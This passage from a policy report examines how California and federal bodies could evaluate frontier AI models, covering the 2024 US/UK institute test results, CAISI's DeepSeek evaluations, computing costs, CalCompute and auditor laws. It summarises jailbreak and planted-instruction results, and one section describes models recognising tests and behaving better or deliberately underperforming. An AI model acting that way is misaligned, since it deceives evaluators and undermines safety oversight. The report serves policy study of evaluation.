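The evidence that o1 was better is stronger, though still modest. It solved 18 challenges, including all 14 that Sonnet solved. If the two models had been equally good, there would have been a one in 16 chance that o1 solved all four of the challenges that only one model solved. The margins of error also don't account for the testers' choices, such as how they designed the agent.

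### The results of the two joint tests

The two institutes ran separate tests and then discussed the methods and findings. The table gives the model's score first, then the best score among the comparison models.

| Tester | Test | Sonnet, November 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% against 35% | 45% against 35% |
| AISI | Nine tasks in improving AI models | 57% against 48% | 48% against 49% |
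| AISI | Five sets of biology questions | Below human experts on three sets, similar on one, slightly better on one | Below human experts on four sets, similar on one |
| UK AISI | Hacking tasks for technical people without security training | 90% against 82% | 79% against 90% |
| UK AISI | Hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% against 29% | 46% or 36%, against 46% |
| UK AISI | Software engineering | 66% against 64% | 50% against 67% |
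| UK AISI | General reasoning | 47% against 35% | 57% against 58% |

UK AISI tested biology too but did not publish the results.

No model solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the first human team to solve them more than 75 minutes. Sonnet and o1 failed all of the harder British tasks at apprentice level or above that involved planning and carrying out a long attack. By these measures, the models of 2024 could help a beginner with parts of an attack but could not replace an experienced hacker.

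The US AISI found o1 the best at hacking of the models it compared, while UK AISI found it no better than Sonnet and possibly worse. Differences in the tests' contents may explain this, since the three challenges that only o1 solved in the US test were all about breaking codes. A government relying on either test alone could have drawn the wrong conclusion about o1's general hacking ability.

The December report also gives o1's score on the apprentice-level tasks as 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results. The detailed results cover 13 such tasks. Six out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number out of 13 gives 36%, so the summary may be right. The mistake doesn't change the main finding, since Sonnet also scored 46%.

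The AI development results were less stable. Sonnet averaged 57% in November, but in December none of the comparison models, including Sonnet, scored above 49%. Between the two tests, the AISI had raised the number of attempts from five to ten and changed the limits on messages and time. Sonnet's score fell by at least eight points even though the model had not changed, so small differences in scores are weak evidence of differences in capability.

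Neither report gives the length of the testing, beyond calling it "a limited period". According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a shorter summary of the first report, the findings were preliminary, and more time and resources could have expanded them. The institutes gave each company its results before release, but stated that nobody should take the results as showing whether a model was safe or ready to release. To stop a release in court, California's attorney general would have needed someone else to make that judgment.

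### Tests of safeguards

The institutes also tried to get Sonnet to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The US AISI succeeded with most requests in every category it tried. UK AISI found that a known attack prepared for the previous version of Sonnet still worked on the new one. On one set of harmful requests, the new version complied 78% of the time on the first attempt and 98% within five attempts. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

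Software did most of the scoring, so UK AISI had people check samples of the responses. These reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time. The o1 report contains no safeguard tests, and the institutes received a version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for the public product.

The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from an advocacy group, says the Sonnet results raise "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". That is fair for the safeguard results, though the institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. It is too strong for the biology results. Sonnet beat human experts on only one of five sets of multiple-choice questions, and those questions were about routine laboratory work.

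### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

After the AISI became CAISI, its most detailed published evaluations were of Chinese models, which President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate. NIST published the first results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, on 30 September 2025. They compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

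The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

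The announcement was openly political. Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates", and CAISI had tested the models' capabilities but also counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims. CAISI used a similar score when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Such bias may concern customers, but measuring it doesn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

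Even so, CAISI did not always report what its political superiors might have preferred. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing one of the previous year's main findings. It also named its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the tests that made DeepSeek look bad.

CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI combined results from nine benchmarks in five fields using a method from school testing, which treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, with a model's chance of solving a task depending on the difference between them.

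On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

However, a single scale hides large differences between fields. V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on each of the three mathematics tests, but it scored 32% on the hacking test, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, although a country worried about cyberattacks would care much more about hacking than the other four. The hacking score was partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges and inferred the results of the rest.

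CAISI emphasized that V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not chosen for its own report, including a private software test called PortBench. V4 Pro scored 74% on an older public software test and 44% on PortBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, so the drop is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained its model to do well on the public test. PortBench may be harder, and harder tests separate the best models from the rest.

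UK AISI's figures suggest a smaller gap in hacking. On 70 tasks that each test a narrow skill, UK AISI found V4 Pro comparable to an Anthropic model released five months earlier. The two estimates could both be correct because the British one covers only hacking and uses different tasks. Policymakers who quote either estimate as American AI's lead over Chinese AI are claiming more than the tests support.

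The gap matters for safety because companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and keep it, so the gap is a rough estimate of how long governments have before an ability becomes freely available. In UK AISI's 2025 tests, open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones.

CAISI and UK AISI still test models together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Moonshot's latest model was significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading models. The assessment appeared a month after the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its work, so the restriction evidently had exceptions.

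The published record shows that CAISI can carefully compare public models. It shows much less about CAISI's tests of unreleased American models, which would matter most to a safety regulator, and outsiders cannot check the unpublished results.

### The interagency taskforce and secret knowledge

On 20 November 2024, the day after the Sonnet report came out, the Commerce Department announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The AISI chaired it. The other members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and included the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The members were to develop tests together and jointly assess national security risks.

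The arrangement let an institute of about a dozen people borrow experts it could never have hired. In a small example from the o1 report, specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, read records of the model's hacking attempts. They judged how realistic the challenges were and what the results might mean for real attacks, which an automatic score could not have shown.

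The federal government's biggest advantage over a state is its access to classified information. If a model produces a plausible design for part of a nuclear weapon, a physicist without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether it would work, because the correct answer is classified. The test questions may also be classified, since a list of what the government worries about would help a weapon-maker. If the model's answer is right, it could be classified too, and then only cleared staff could handle it, on approved computers.

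Federal law treats information about nuclear weapons design as restricted by default, whoever produces it. The Energy Department and its laboratories control access, and a state cannot grant it to its own employees. The federal government clears some state employees, mainly for work on terrorism and cyber threats, but it decides who gets a clearance and what they may see. A California office would therefore have depended on the federal government for the most sensitive part of its work.

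The federal advantage is overwhelming for nuclear weapons and substantial for cyberattacks at the level of a foreign intelligence service. On UK AISI's six-level scale of hacking skill, the top two levels are for governments, and none of UK AISI's 2024 tasks reached them. The advantage is smaller in biology, where far more of the relevant knowledge is in published research. US AISI's 2024 biology tests used nothing secret, so a state office with good biologists could have matched that work.

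### What California could have drawn on

California had plenty of expertise outside its government, and much of the AISI's testing in 2024 relied on it. Stanford researchers created Cybench and the benchmark for improving AI models, and FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit, created LAB-Bench. UK AISI adapted just over half of its software and reasoning task families from METR, which is based in Berkeley. The AISI's main benchmarks were all public, and so is Inspect, the UK AISI testing software that both institutes used.

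A small state team could therefore have run tests similar to the American half of the 2024 tests on a released model. It would have needed engineers to fix broken tasks and improve the tools, and someone to read enough of the records to catch mistakes, with Cybench alone involving 400 attempts per model. The team could have checked a developer's public claims and learned to recognize weak testing, the skill the Frontier Model Division would have needed most.

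The state's universities could also have supplied specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security for occasional work. The University of California has constitutional independence, so the state could have paid it or asked for its help but could not simply have assigned its staff to the work. Some of the most qualified professors advise or receive money from AI companies, so the state would have needed checks like those SB 1047 set for Board members.

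The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services, is less suited to running these tests. It shares information about threats and helps public bodies respond to attacks, but testing AI models was not part of its job. Because its staff work in defense, they know how real networks detect intruders and could have told testers whether an attack that worked on a practice network would have gone unnoticed on a real one.

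The most relevant scientific staff in the state worked at federal laboratories. Lawrence Livermore designs nuclear weapons and studies biological threats, and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, has a site next door. Lawrence Berkeley and SLAC do mostly open research. The Energy Department owns all four, but the University of California manages Lawrence Berkeley and is a partner in the company that manages Livermore, and Stanford runs SLAC.

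These laboratories are in California, but they are federal. They can work for outside customers, including states, if the Energy Department approves, and the customer normally pays the full cost. California might have hired Livermore to design an unclassified biology test, but it could not have made Livermore share classified knowledge. The federal government could also have refused the work altogether if it disagreed with the state about AI.

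With enough money, California could have assembled a competent team to test public models, though the team would have known less about nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks than the federal institute. The state would still have had to persuade companies to give it access to models before release.

### A higher bar in 2026

The tests of 2024 would no longer be enough. Most of UK AISI's hacking tasks at that time were at the lowest two of its six difficulty levels, and only two tasks required an expert. UK AISI predicted that it would need harder tasks as models improved. Its 70 narrow tasks in 2026 cover four difficulty levels, and each model gets five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. One model can therefore use up to 875 million tokens on this set alone, and people can read only a small sample of what it does.

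The tasks are also still "narrow", each testing a limited skill. A real attack combines many skills over days, so a model might pass every narrow test and still fail at a complete attack, or make up for a weakness in one skill with another. Testing complete attacks requires larger practice networks and more time for each attempt. An office would also need to keep building new tasks, because a fixed set will soon be out of date.

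According to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, some recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior. Invented company names, unusually tidy files or a problem with one neat solution can reveal a test environment. A model may then behave better than it would with a real customer, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability.

For example, suppose a model takes a dangerous action in 10% of real situations where it has the chance. It recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other 20% it behaves as it normally would, so testers see the dangerous action in only 2% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 2% instead of 10%.

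A model's recognition that it is being tested affects some results more than others. If a model breaks into a practice network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognized the network as fake. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have had the ability and not used it. Recognition is most likely to distort tests of what a model does without instructions, because the model might act differently when it identifies the situation as a test.

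Evaluators can make their tasks more realistic, for example by basing them on records of ordinary use. They can also compare a model's behavior in obvious and disguised tests or, if they have access to its written reasoning, search it for signs that the model suspected a test. Rost doubts that even access to a model's weights and full training logs would solve the problem of models recognizing tests. However, he takes his claim about recognition from earlier research, and his paper compares governance systems without running experiments on models. Access to weights and logs can still expose some cases, though it can't guarantee that testers will find them all.

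A state office that only read developers' reports would have found recognition almost impossible to detect. It could have asked whether the developer had looked for signs of recognition and how often it had found them, but checking the answer would have required the test records and preferably the model as well.

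## Computing power and the CalCompute plan

The computing power an evaluator needs depends mostly on whose machines run the model. If the developer runs it, the evaluator needs only ordinary rented computers. An evaluator that runs its own copy needs specialized chips with enough memory to hold the model. Training a frontier model from scratch takes a cluster larger than most governments own. SB 1047 included a plan for a public cluster, CalCompute, but California could have done most evaluation work without one.

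### Querying a model on the developer's computers

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 tasks and ten attempts at each, and every attempt uses a million tokens. The test would use 10 billion tokens and, at $10 per million, cost $100,000, or 1% of CAISI's annual budget. At CAISI's pace of about two evaluations a month, tests of this size would cost $2.4 million a year if developers charged full price.

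An agent can use up a million tokens quickly because it usually rereads the whole record of its work before each new step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model has read about a million tokens after 44 steps and about five million after 100. Doubling the length of a task therefore roughly quadruples the tokens. Companies often charge much less for text that a model has just read, which reduces the increase in cost, but long tasks are still by far the most expensive to test.

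Many useful tests are cheaper. UK AISI's 70 narrow hacking tasks, which take up to 875 million tokens per model, would cost at most $8,750 per model at the same price. Comparing a new model with four older ones on the $100,000 test would raise the total to $500,000, unless the testers could reuse earlier scores.

The testers also need computers to run the practice networks that the model attacks. If each of the 10,000 attempts took an hour on a machine that rents for $1 an hour, this would add $10,000 to the cost. A government could do all of this testing without owning a supercomputer.

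### Hosting the weights

Some tests can't run on the developer's computers. The questions may be classified, or the testers may not want to reveal their methods to a foreign developer. If the model is open, the testers can download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

The main constraint is memory. The DeepSeek models that CAISI tested in 2025 have 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard AI server holds eight chips. Nvidia's H100 chips have 80 gigabytes each, so a server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes, too little to hold the model. The later H200 chips have 141 gigabytes each, which gives a server 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the weights and the model's working memory. Storing each weight in two bytes would double the memory needed for the weights and require a second H200 server.

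If each chip rents for $3 an hour, an H200 server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month. A server processing 10,000 tokens a second would finish the 10-billion-token test in about 12 days, for $6,700. A badly configured one processing only 1,000 tokens a second would take almost four months and cost $67,000. Both figures are below the $100,000 for querying, but they exclude the cost of engineers to keep the server working and of idle time between tests.

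Securing an unreleased American model could easily cost more than the chips. The weights may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor or a foreign government, so the host would need guarded rooms, vetted staff and a network that outsiders can't reach.

### Altering and training models

Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than hosting it because ordinary training stores several extra numbers for every weight. At a typical 16 bytes per weight, a DeepSeek model of that size needs almost 11,000 gigabytes, or ten H200 servers. Methods that train only a small set of added weights can need little more memory than hosting.

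Computing can be cheap or extremely expensive, depending on how much training the testers do. An H100 or H200 GPU can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and might average 40% of that in practice. At $3 an hour per GPU, fine-tuning with 10^23 operations would cost about $208,000.

The Frontier Model Division would have needed evidence from experiments like this to update its fine-tuning threshold. But that threshold started at 3 × 10^25 operations, 300 times as many as this experiment used, and one run of that size would cost more than $62 million. A public body could have afforded to test only the lower part of the range.

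An evaluator could not realistically train a covered model from scratch. The California Legislature's threshold for a large computing cluster is 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of its theoretical maximum speed, or 11.6 days at full speed. The chips alone would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each.

The bill didn't say how precise the operations had to be, and the same chips perform about twice as many when they work with 8-bit numbers. At that precision, 50,000 H100s would have been enough to count as a large cluster.

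The estimates in the table depend on the assumed prices and speeds, but no reasonable change in those assumptions would close the gap between testing a model and training one.

| Work | Example | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a hosted model | 10,000 attempts of a million tokens each | $100,000 |
| Hosting the weights | The same test on one rented server | $6,700 to $67,000 |
| Light fine-tuning | Ten rented servers for a day | $5,760 |
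| Heavy fine-tuning | 10^23 operations | $208,000 |
| Training a covered model | 10^26 operations | $208 million |

### The computing open to the AISI in 2024

The tests the AISI published that year mostly needed the cheapest kind of computing. OpenAI and Anthropic hosted their own models, and the institute ran the practice systems. Even so, the cost of generating repeated answers limited one of its biology tests.

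NIST's own computers were modest, but other federal agencies had powerful ones. The Department of Energy's Frontier machine, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the world's fastest supercomputer for most of 2024. It has nearly 38,000 chips, and its theoretical maximum at the precision used for AI training is about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. That is about a seventh of SB 1047's threshold for a large cluster. At that speed, Frontier would need at least 80 days to perform 10^26 operations, but it could host or fine-tune any open model of the time.

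The department, a member of the AISI's interagency taskforce, also runs classified computers for its weapons laboratories. For tests that involve nuclear secrets, having an approved computer and cleared staff matters much more than speed. California could not have rented an equivalent from a commercial cloud company.

The National Science Foundation opened another route to computing power in January 2024, when it launched the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Federal agencies and private companies contributed computing time, models and data, and researchers applied for a share. This process suited a university team planning a study of model safety better than it suited the AISI's urgent work, because a tester with two weeks before a release can't wait for a committee to approve an application. The pilot was also small compared with the full resource, which a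 federal task force had estimated in 2023 would cost $2.6 billion over its first six years.

The institute therefore had access to more computing power than one would expect from its budget, but it had to share nearly all of it with scientists in other fields.

### CalCompute in SB 1047

The July 2024 text required California's Department of Technology to commission consultants to create CalCompute, a computing cluster. It would focus mainly on research into the safe deployment of large AI models and on "fostering equitable innovation". The consultants had to include people from national laboratories and universities. They would study the prices of commercial cloud companies, propose a way to choose projects, and consider whether the cluster would help the state keep its technology staff. They also had to assess what computing and expertise California could call on quickly in a security,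 health or natural disaster emergency.

By then Wiener had agreed to place the CalCompute cluster in the state's university system instead of the Department of Technology, according to the June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The final text could only require "reasonable efforts" to establish CalCompute within the University of California (UC). It replaced the consultants with a 14-member consortium in GovOps, drawn from universities, national laboratories, labor organizations, public interest groups, technical experts and state agencies. The consultants were supposed to create a cluster, but the consortium only had to write a framework for one, including a cost estimate, by 1 January 2026.

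In both versions, work on CalCompute would not start until the legislature funded it in a budget. California normally passes its budget in June, so if the money had come in the first regular budget after the bill, the consortium would have had about six months to form and write its report. The report was due on the day the enlarged Board of Frontier Models was to take office, so the Board would have started work with, at best, a plan for a cluster.

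### Whether CalCompute was meant for testing

Neither version of SB 1047 required anyone to test covered models on CalCompute, though the July wording about research on safe deployment sounds close to evaluation. A university team could have used the cluster to test open models, but the July text gave the Division no right to use it, and the two would have belonged to different offices. The final text dropped the reference to research on safe deployment. Under that version, the consortium would have planned a cluster to promote AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by supporting research and giving more people access to computing.

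In his statement for the June analysis, Wiener called CalCompute a research cluster that would let startups, researchers and community groups "participate in the development of large-scale AI systems". He presented it as the part of the bill that would help the industry grow.

A shared cluster would also have been a poor place for an unreleased model. Its developer would have had to trust the state to protect the model's weights on a system open to other companies, and the bill did not require it to hand them over. The developer would almost certainly have kept the model on its own computers, in which case state testers would not have needed CalCompute.

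CalCompute could have helped oversight indirectly. Academics might have used it to run fine-tuning experiments on open models, giving state officials evidence for the thresholds they had to update. But the cluster would first have had to be built, and the consortium would have had to favor these experiments over the many other projects competing for computing time.

### The second attempt, in SB 53

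CalCompute returned in SB 53 with the deadline moved to 1 January 2027. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the cluster was proposed because universities lacked the computing power to do research at the scale of large developers. The committee wrote in its opening summary that the cluster would support "AI research and safety testing", a clearer link to evaluation than anything in the bill's text. UC was among SB 53's registered supporters.

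The new consortium also has 14 members, but the law fixes how many come from each group. GovOps appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Assembly Speaker appoints three labor representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from public interest and similar groups. The law doesn't reserve a seat for a model evaluator, though the technical experts could include one.

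GovOps estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million, covering expert contractors, infrastructure planning and staff to manage the project and write the report. It expected to rely on contract workers because the deadline was short. GovOps could not break the figure down for the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, whose own estimate ranged from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars. The committee said the cost to UC of operating the cluster was unknown but potentially significant, and that private donations might cover some of it.

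The law again made the work depend on an appropriation, and progress has been slow. UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does*, a page from a group campaigning for the cluster, reported in May 2026 that nobody had been appointed because the legislature had not yet provided the money. The coalition was collecting nominations and doing its own research on the seven subjects the report must cover. The state's register of reports owed to the legislature lists a January 2027 deadline for the framework but no filing date (*Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*). Even if the 2026 budget included the money, the consortium would have had about six months to complete the work.

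California's public colleges have begun planning their own AI computing. According to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), the community colleges are asking the state for $21 million for a more independent AI network, and UC is considering a similar network but has not formally proposed one. The colleges mainly want cheaper and more secure alternatives to products such as ChatGPT. The same hardware could host an open model for safety tests, but only if someone reserved time for them.

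### The price of a public cluster

Other governments' clusters give some idea of what CalCompute might cost. The University of Utah's Redtail, which went online in July 2026, cost an estimated $50 million, of which the state legislature paid $15 million, according to KPCW's *University of Utah’s ‘AI supercomputer’ debuts among fastest systems in the world* (2026). It ranked 159th among the world's supercomputers. The university's existing computing center operates it, and researchers, state organizations and businesses can use it.

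New York's Empire AI is much larger. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in January 2024 as a shared cluster for the state's universities, housed at the University at Buffalo. The plan called for more than $400 million, including up to $275 million from the state. Commitments passed $500 million the following year. New York is buying the machines in stages, so the total covers several generations of hardware.

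Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a cluster in Bristol with more than 5,400 chips, and promised UK AISI priority access to its public research computers. California did not promise the Division similar access. A cluster of 100,000 chips, large enough to meet SB 1047's threshold, would cost more than £4 billion at Isambard-AI's price per chip.

Redtail's $50 million would pay for 500 tests at $100,000 each, or two a month for more than 20 years, and AI hardware goes out of date long before then. Spread over five years, Redtail costs $10 million a year before electricity and staff, as much as CAISI's whole budget.

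Owning a cluster can still be worth the money for a university system with thousands of researchers to keep it busy. An evaluation office would use one in bursts, when a new model arrives, so renting makes more sense. But CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", which SB 53 carried over from SB 1047, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. At $24 an hour per server, the $2.5 million that GovOps wanted for planning would rent 11 servers around the clock for a year.

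## Using outside auditors instead of government testers

A government that cannot test AI models itself can require developers to hire private auditors. The government writes the rules, the auditors check compliance, and officials read the results and discipline auditors who do bad work. SB 1047 took this approach from June 2024 onward, and legislators in California and Illinois returned to it in 2026. It requires fewer public employees than a testing institute, but it works only if competent auditors exist and officials can recognize a bad audit.

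### The auditor's role in three drafts of SB 1047

The June 2024 draft gave auditors the most power. The Frontier Model Division would have accredited them for three years at a time. From 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. By refusing the certificate, an auditor could have held up a release, which the Division itself could not have done. The developer might then have tried a more lenient auditor, so the effectiveness of the audits would have depended heavily on how strictly the Division accredited auditors.

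In July, the California Legislature replaced accreditation with audit guidance. Developers still had to hire an auditor every year from 2028, but they could choose anyone who followed "best practices for auditors" and no longer needed a certificate to release a model.

The final bill moved the first audits forward to 2026 and restored some state control. GovOps would have written binding rules to protect the integrity and independence of audits, but the rules were not due until 1 January 2027, so auditors could have worked for a year without them. The state still would not have approved individual auditors.

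### What the auditor could see and had to report

Under the final bill, the auditor's report had to assess in detail what the developer had done to comply, list any violations and recommend improvements. It also had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor had to sign the report.

The bill gave the auditor a right to unredacted materials "as necessary" for this work, a right the July draft had not mentioned. "Materials" most naturally means documents and test records. An auditor might have argued that it needed the model too, but the bill did not explicitly include it.

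The final bill also introduced penalties for auditors, but poor drafting left the limit for an auditor's first offense unclear. The $50,000 limit for a first violation refers to the rules for computing clusters. The bill set limits of $100,000 for a later violation and $10 million in total for related violations.

The clause also specifically cites paragraph 6 of the audit rules, which requires developers to publish the report, but the ban on knowingly misrepresenting facts is in paragraph 7. That mistake might not have mattered, because the penalties also applied to auditors who broke the other audit rules intentionally or recklessly, though not to those who were only careless.

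### Checking compliance and testing the model

SB 1047 would have required an audit of the developer's compliance, not an evaluation of the model, but some of the developer's duties are hard to check without expertise in testing models. For example, developers would have had to take "reasonable care" in designing their tests, and they would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

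An accountant could confirm from the records that a developer had reported its model's biology score correctly, but it might take a biologist to notice that the questions covered only routine laboratory work and that a low score was therefore no evidence of safety.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a more demanding arrangement, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. Independent evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and could expect reasonable answers to their questions. With that access, they could test the developer's claims themselves. They would then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with its main claims about risk.

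### California's registry and verification organizations

An early version of SB 53 required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. According to the committee, no bill requiring independent audits of AI systems had become law in California by July 2026, despite numerous attempts. The committee blamed the lack of rules about who may conduct audits and what standards they must apply. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that begin to set such rules.

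The first, AB 1405, creates a registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering with GovOps, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must pay an annual fee, list the laws under which they conduct audits, and describe their procedures, but they do not have to pass an examination. GovOps must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. It can remove auditors who break the rules, but must first give them a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

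The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An organization that only measures whether a model can write malicious software would probably not have to register.

The second law, SB 813, comes closer to evaluation. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, although the site's summary still describes an earlier version. By 1 January 2028, GovOps must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, so GovOps will need someone who can judge whether they are sound.

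SB 813 does not require verification organizations to assess compliance with state law, although CIO Dive describes them as doing so. The law's wording is confusing because it defines a verification organization as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts compliance audits. GovOps will have to decide whether a group that only tests models can qualify.

The framework is voluntary, so no developer has to hire a verification organization, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that an auditor checked it, but the audit does not decide the case. The 2025 version of the bill offered developers a much stronger incentive. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified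 model was not liable for harm unless the other side proved otherwise, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

Legislators also dropped the expert commission that was to run the system. The January 2026 version of the bill, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), included the commission, and by June the bill gave it seven members. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about auditing AI in fields as different as health care, finance and transportation. The final law instead requires GovOps to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups can supply expertise, but GovOps makes the decisions. The Senate approved this version 37 to 0.

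### Who pays and who chooses

SB 1047 would have let each developer choose its own auditor, and the developer would presumably have paid for the audit. California's new laws allow the same thing. This arrangement costs taxpayers little, but an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client.

SB 813 lets verification organizations accept market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own work and from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job with the client that closely involved the subject of the audit.

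AB 1405's rule on auditors' later employment weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. The 2025 version barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

Anthropic's proposal includes an alternative in which the government or a shared fund would pay evaluators so that they did not depend on any one developer. In 2024 the nonprofit METR took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. A state could also assign an auditor to each developer and bill the developer, so that the auditor would not fear losing a client.

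A hypothetical audit firm has five clients who each pay $500,000 a year, and one will leave unless it gets a favorable report. A single $100,000 fine would be too small to deter the firm from complying, even if the state always caught it. Removal from a registry would cost the firm all five clients, or $2.5 million a year. Counting one year of fees, the risk of removal would outweigh the loss of one client only if the state caught more than one bad audit in five. Professional pride and reputation also keep auditors honest, but a registry does little to deter bad audits unless officials can recognize them.

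### Audits in Illinois and in federal proposals

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signaled that he would sign it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill requires large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year, with the first audits due in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

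The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must also explain the audit's methods, name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

The committee does not describe any registration or approval of auditors in Illinois. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but industry groups argue that comprehensive standards for AI audits do not yet exist. Illinois may have to accept whatever standards the first auditors adopt.

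In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would give CAISI a role much like the one California once planned for the Division. CAISI would license verification organizations, review their findings, refer problems to the Attorney General, and suspend or revoke licenses. Large developers would have to hire a licensed organization twice a year and give it access to staff and unredacted records.

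| Scheme | Does it require audits? | Who approves auditors? | Who gets the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Yes, before release, from 2028 | The Division | The Division |
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | The Division |
| SB 1047, final | Yes, yearly from 2026 | Nobody, but GovOps writes binding rules | The Attorney General; the public, with redactions |
| California AB 1405 | No | GovOps registers them from 2029 | The audited company |
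| California SB 813 | No | GovOps designates them, under criteria due by 2028 | Not specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No approval process described | State officials; the public, in summary |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | CAISI | CAISI |

The White House accord of September 2026 is looser than any of the mandatory schemes because the companies that signed it can use either an outside auditor or an outside evaluator. One company could hire an accounting firm to check its paperwork and another could hire specialists to test its models, and both would have met its terms. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would not be breaking the law.

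### How many organizations could do the work

In 2024 very few private organizations had tested frontier models before release. METR measured how well models carried out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, based in London, looked for signs that models would deceive their developers. OpenAI's report on o1 describes tests by both. Each had a few dozen employees at most, and neither specialized in biological or chemical weapons, which a few other groups covered.

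Large accounting and consulting firms already check internal controls for other kinds of software, so SB 1047's first audits would probably have gone to them, perhaps with evaluators as subcontractors.

Industry groups that opposed AB 1405 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They represent companies that would have to pay for audits, so they had an interest in saying so. Their description was more accurate for testing than for compliance work.

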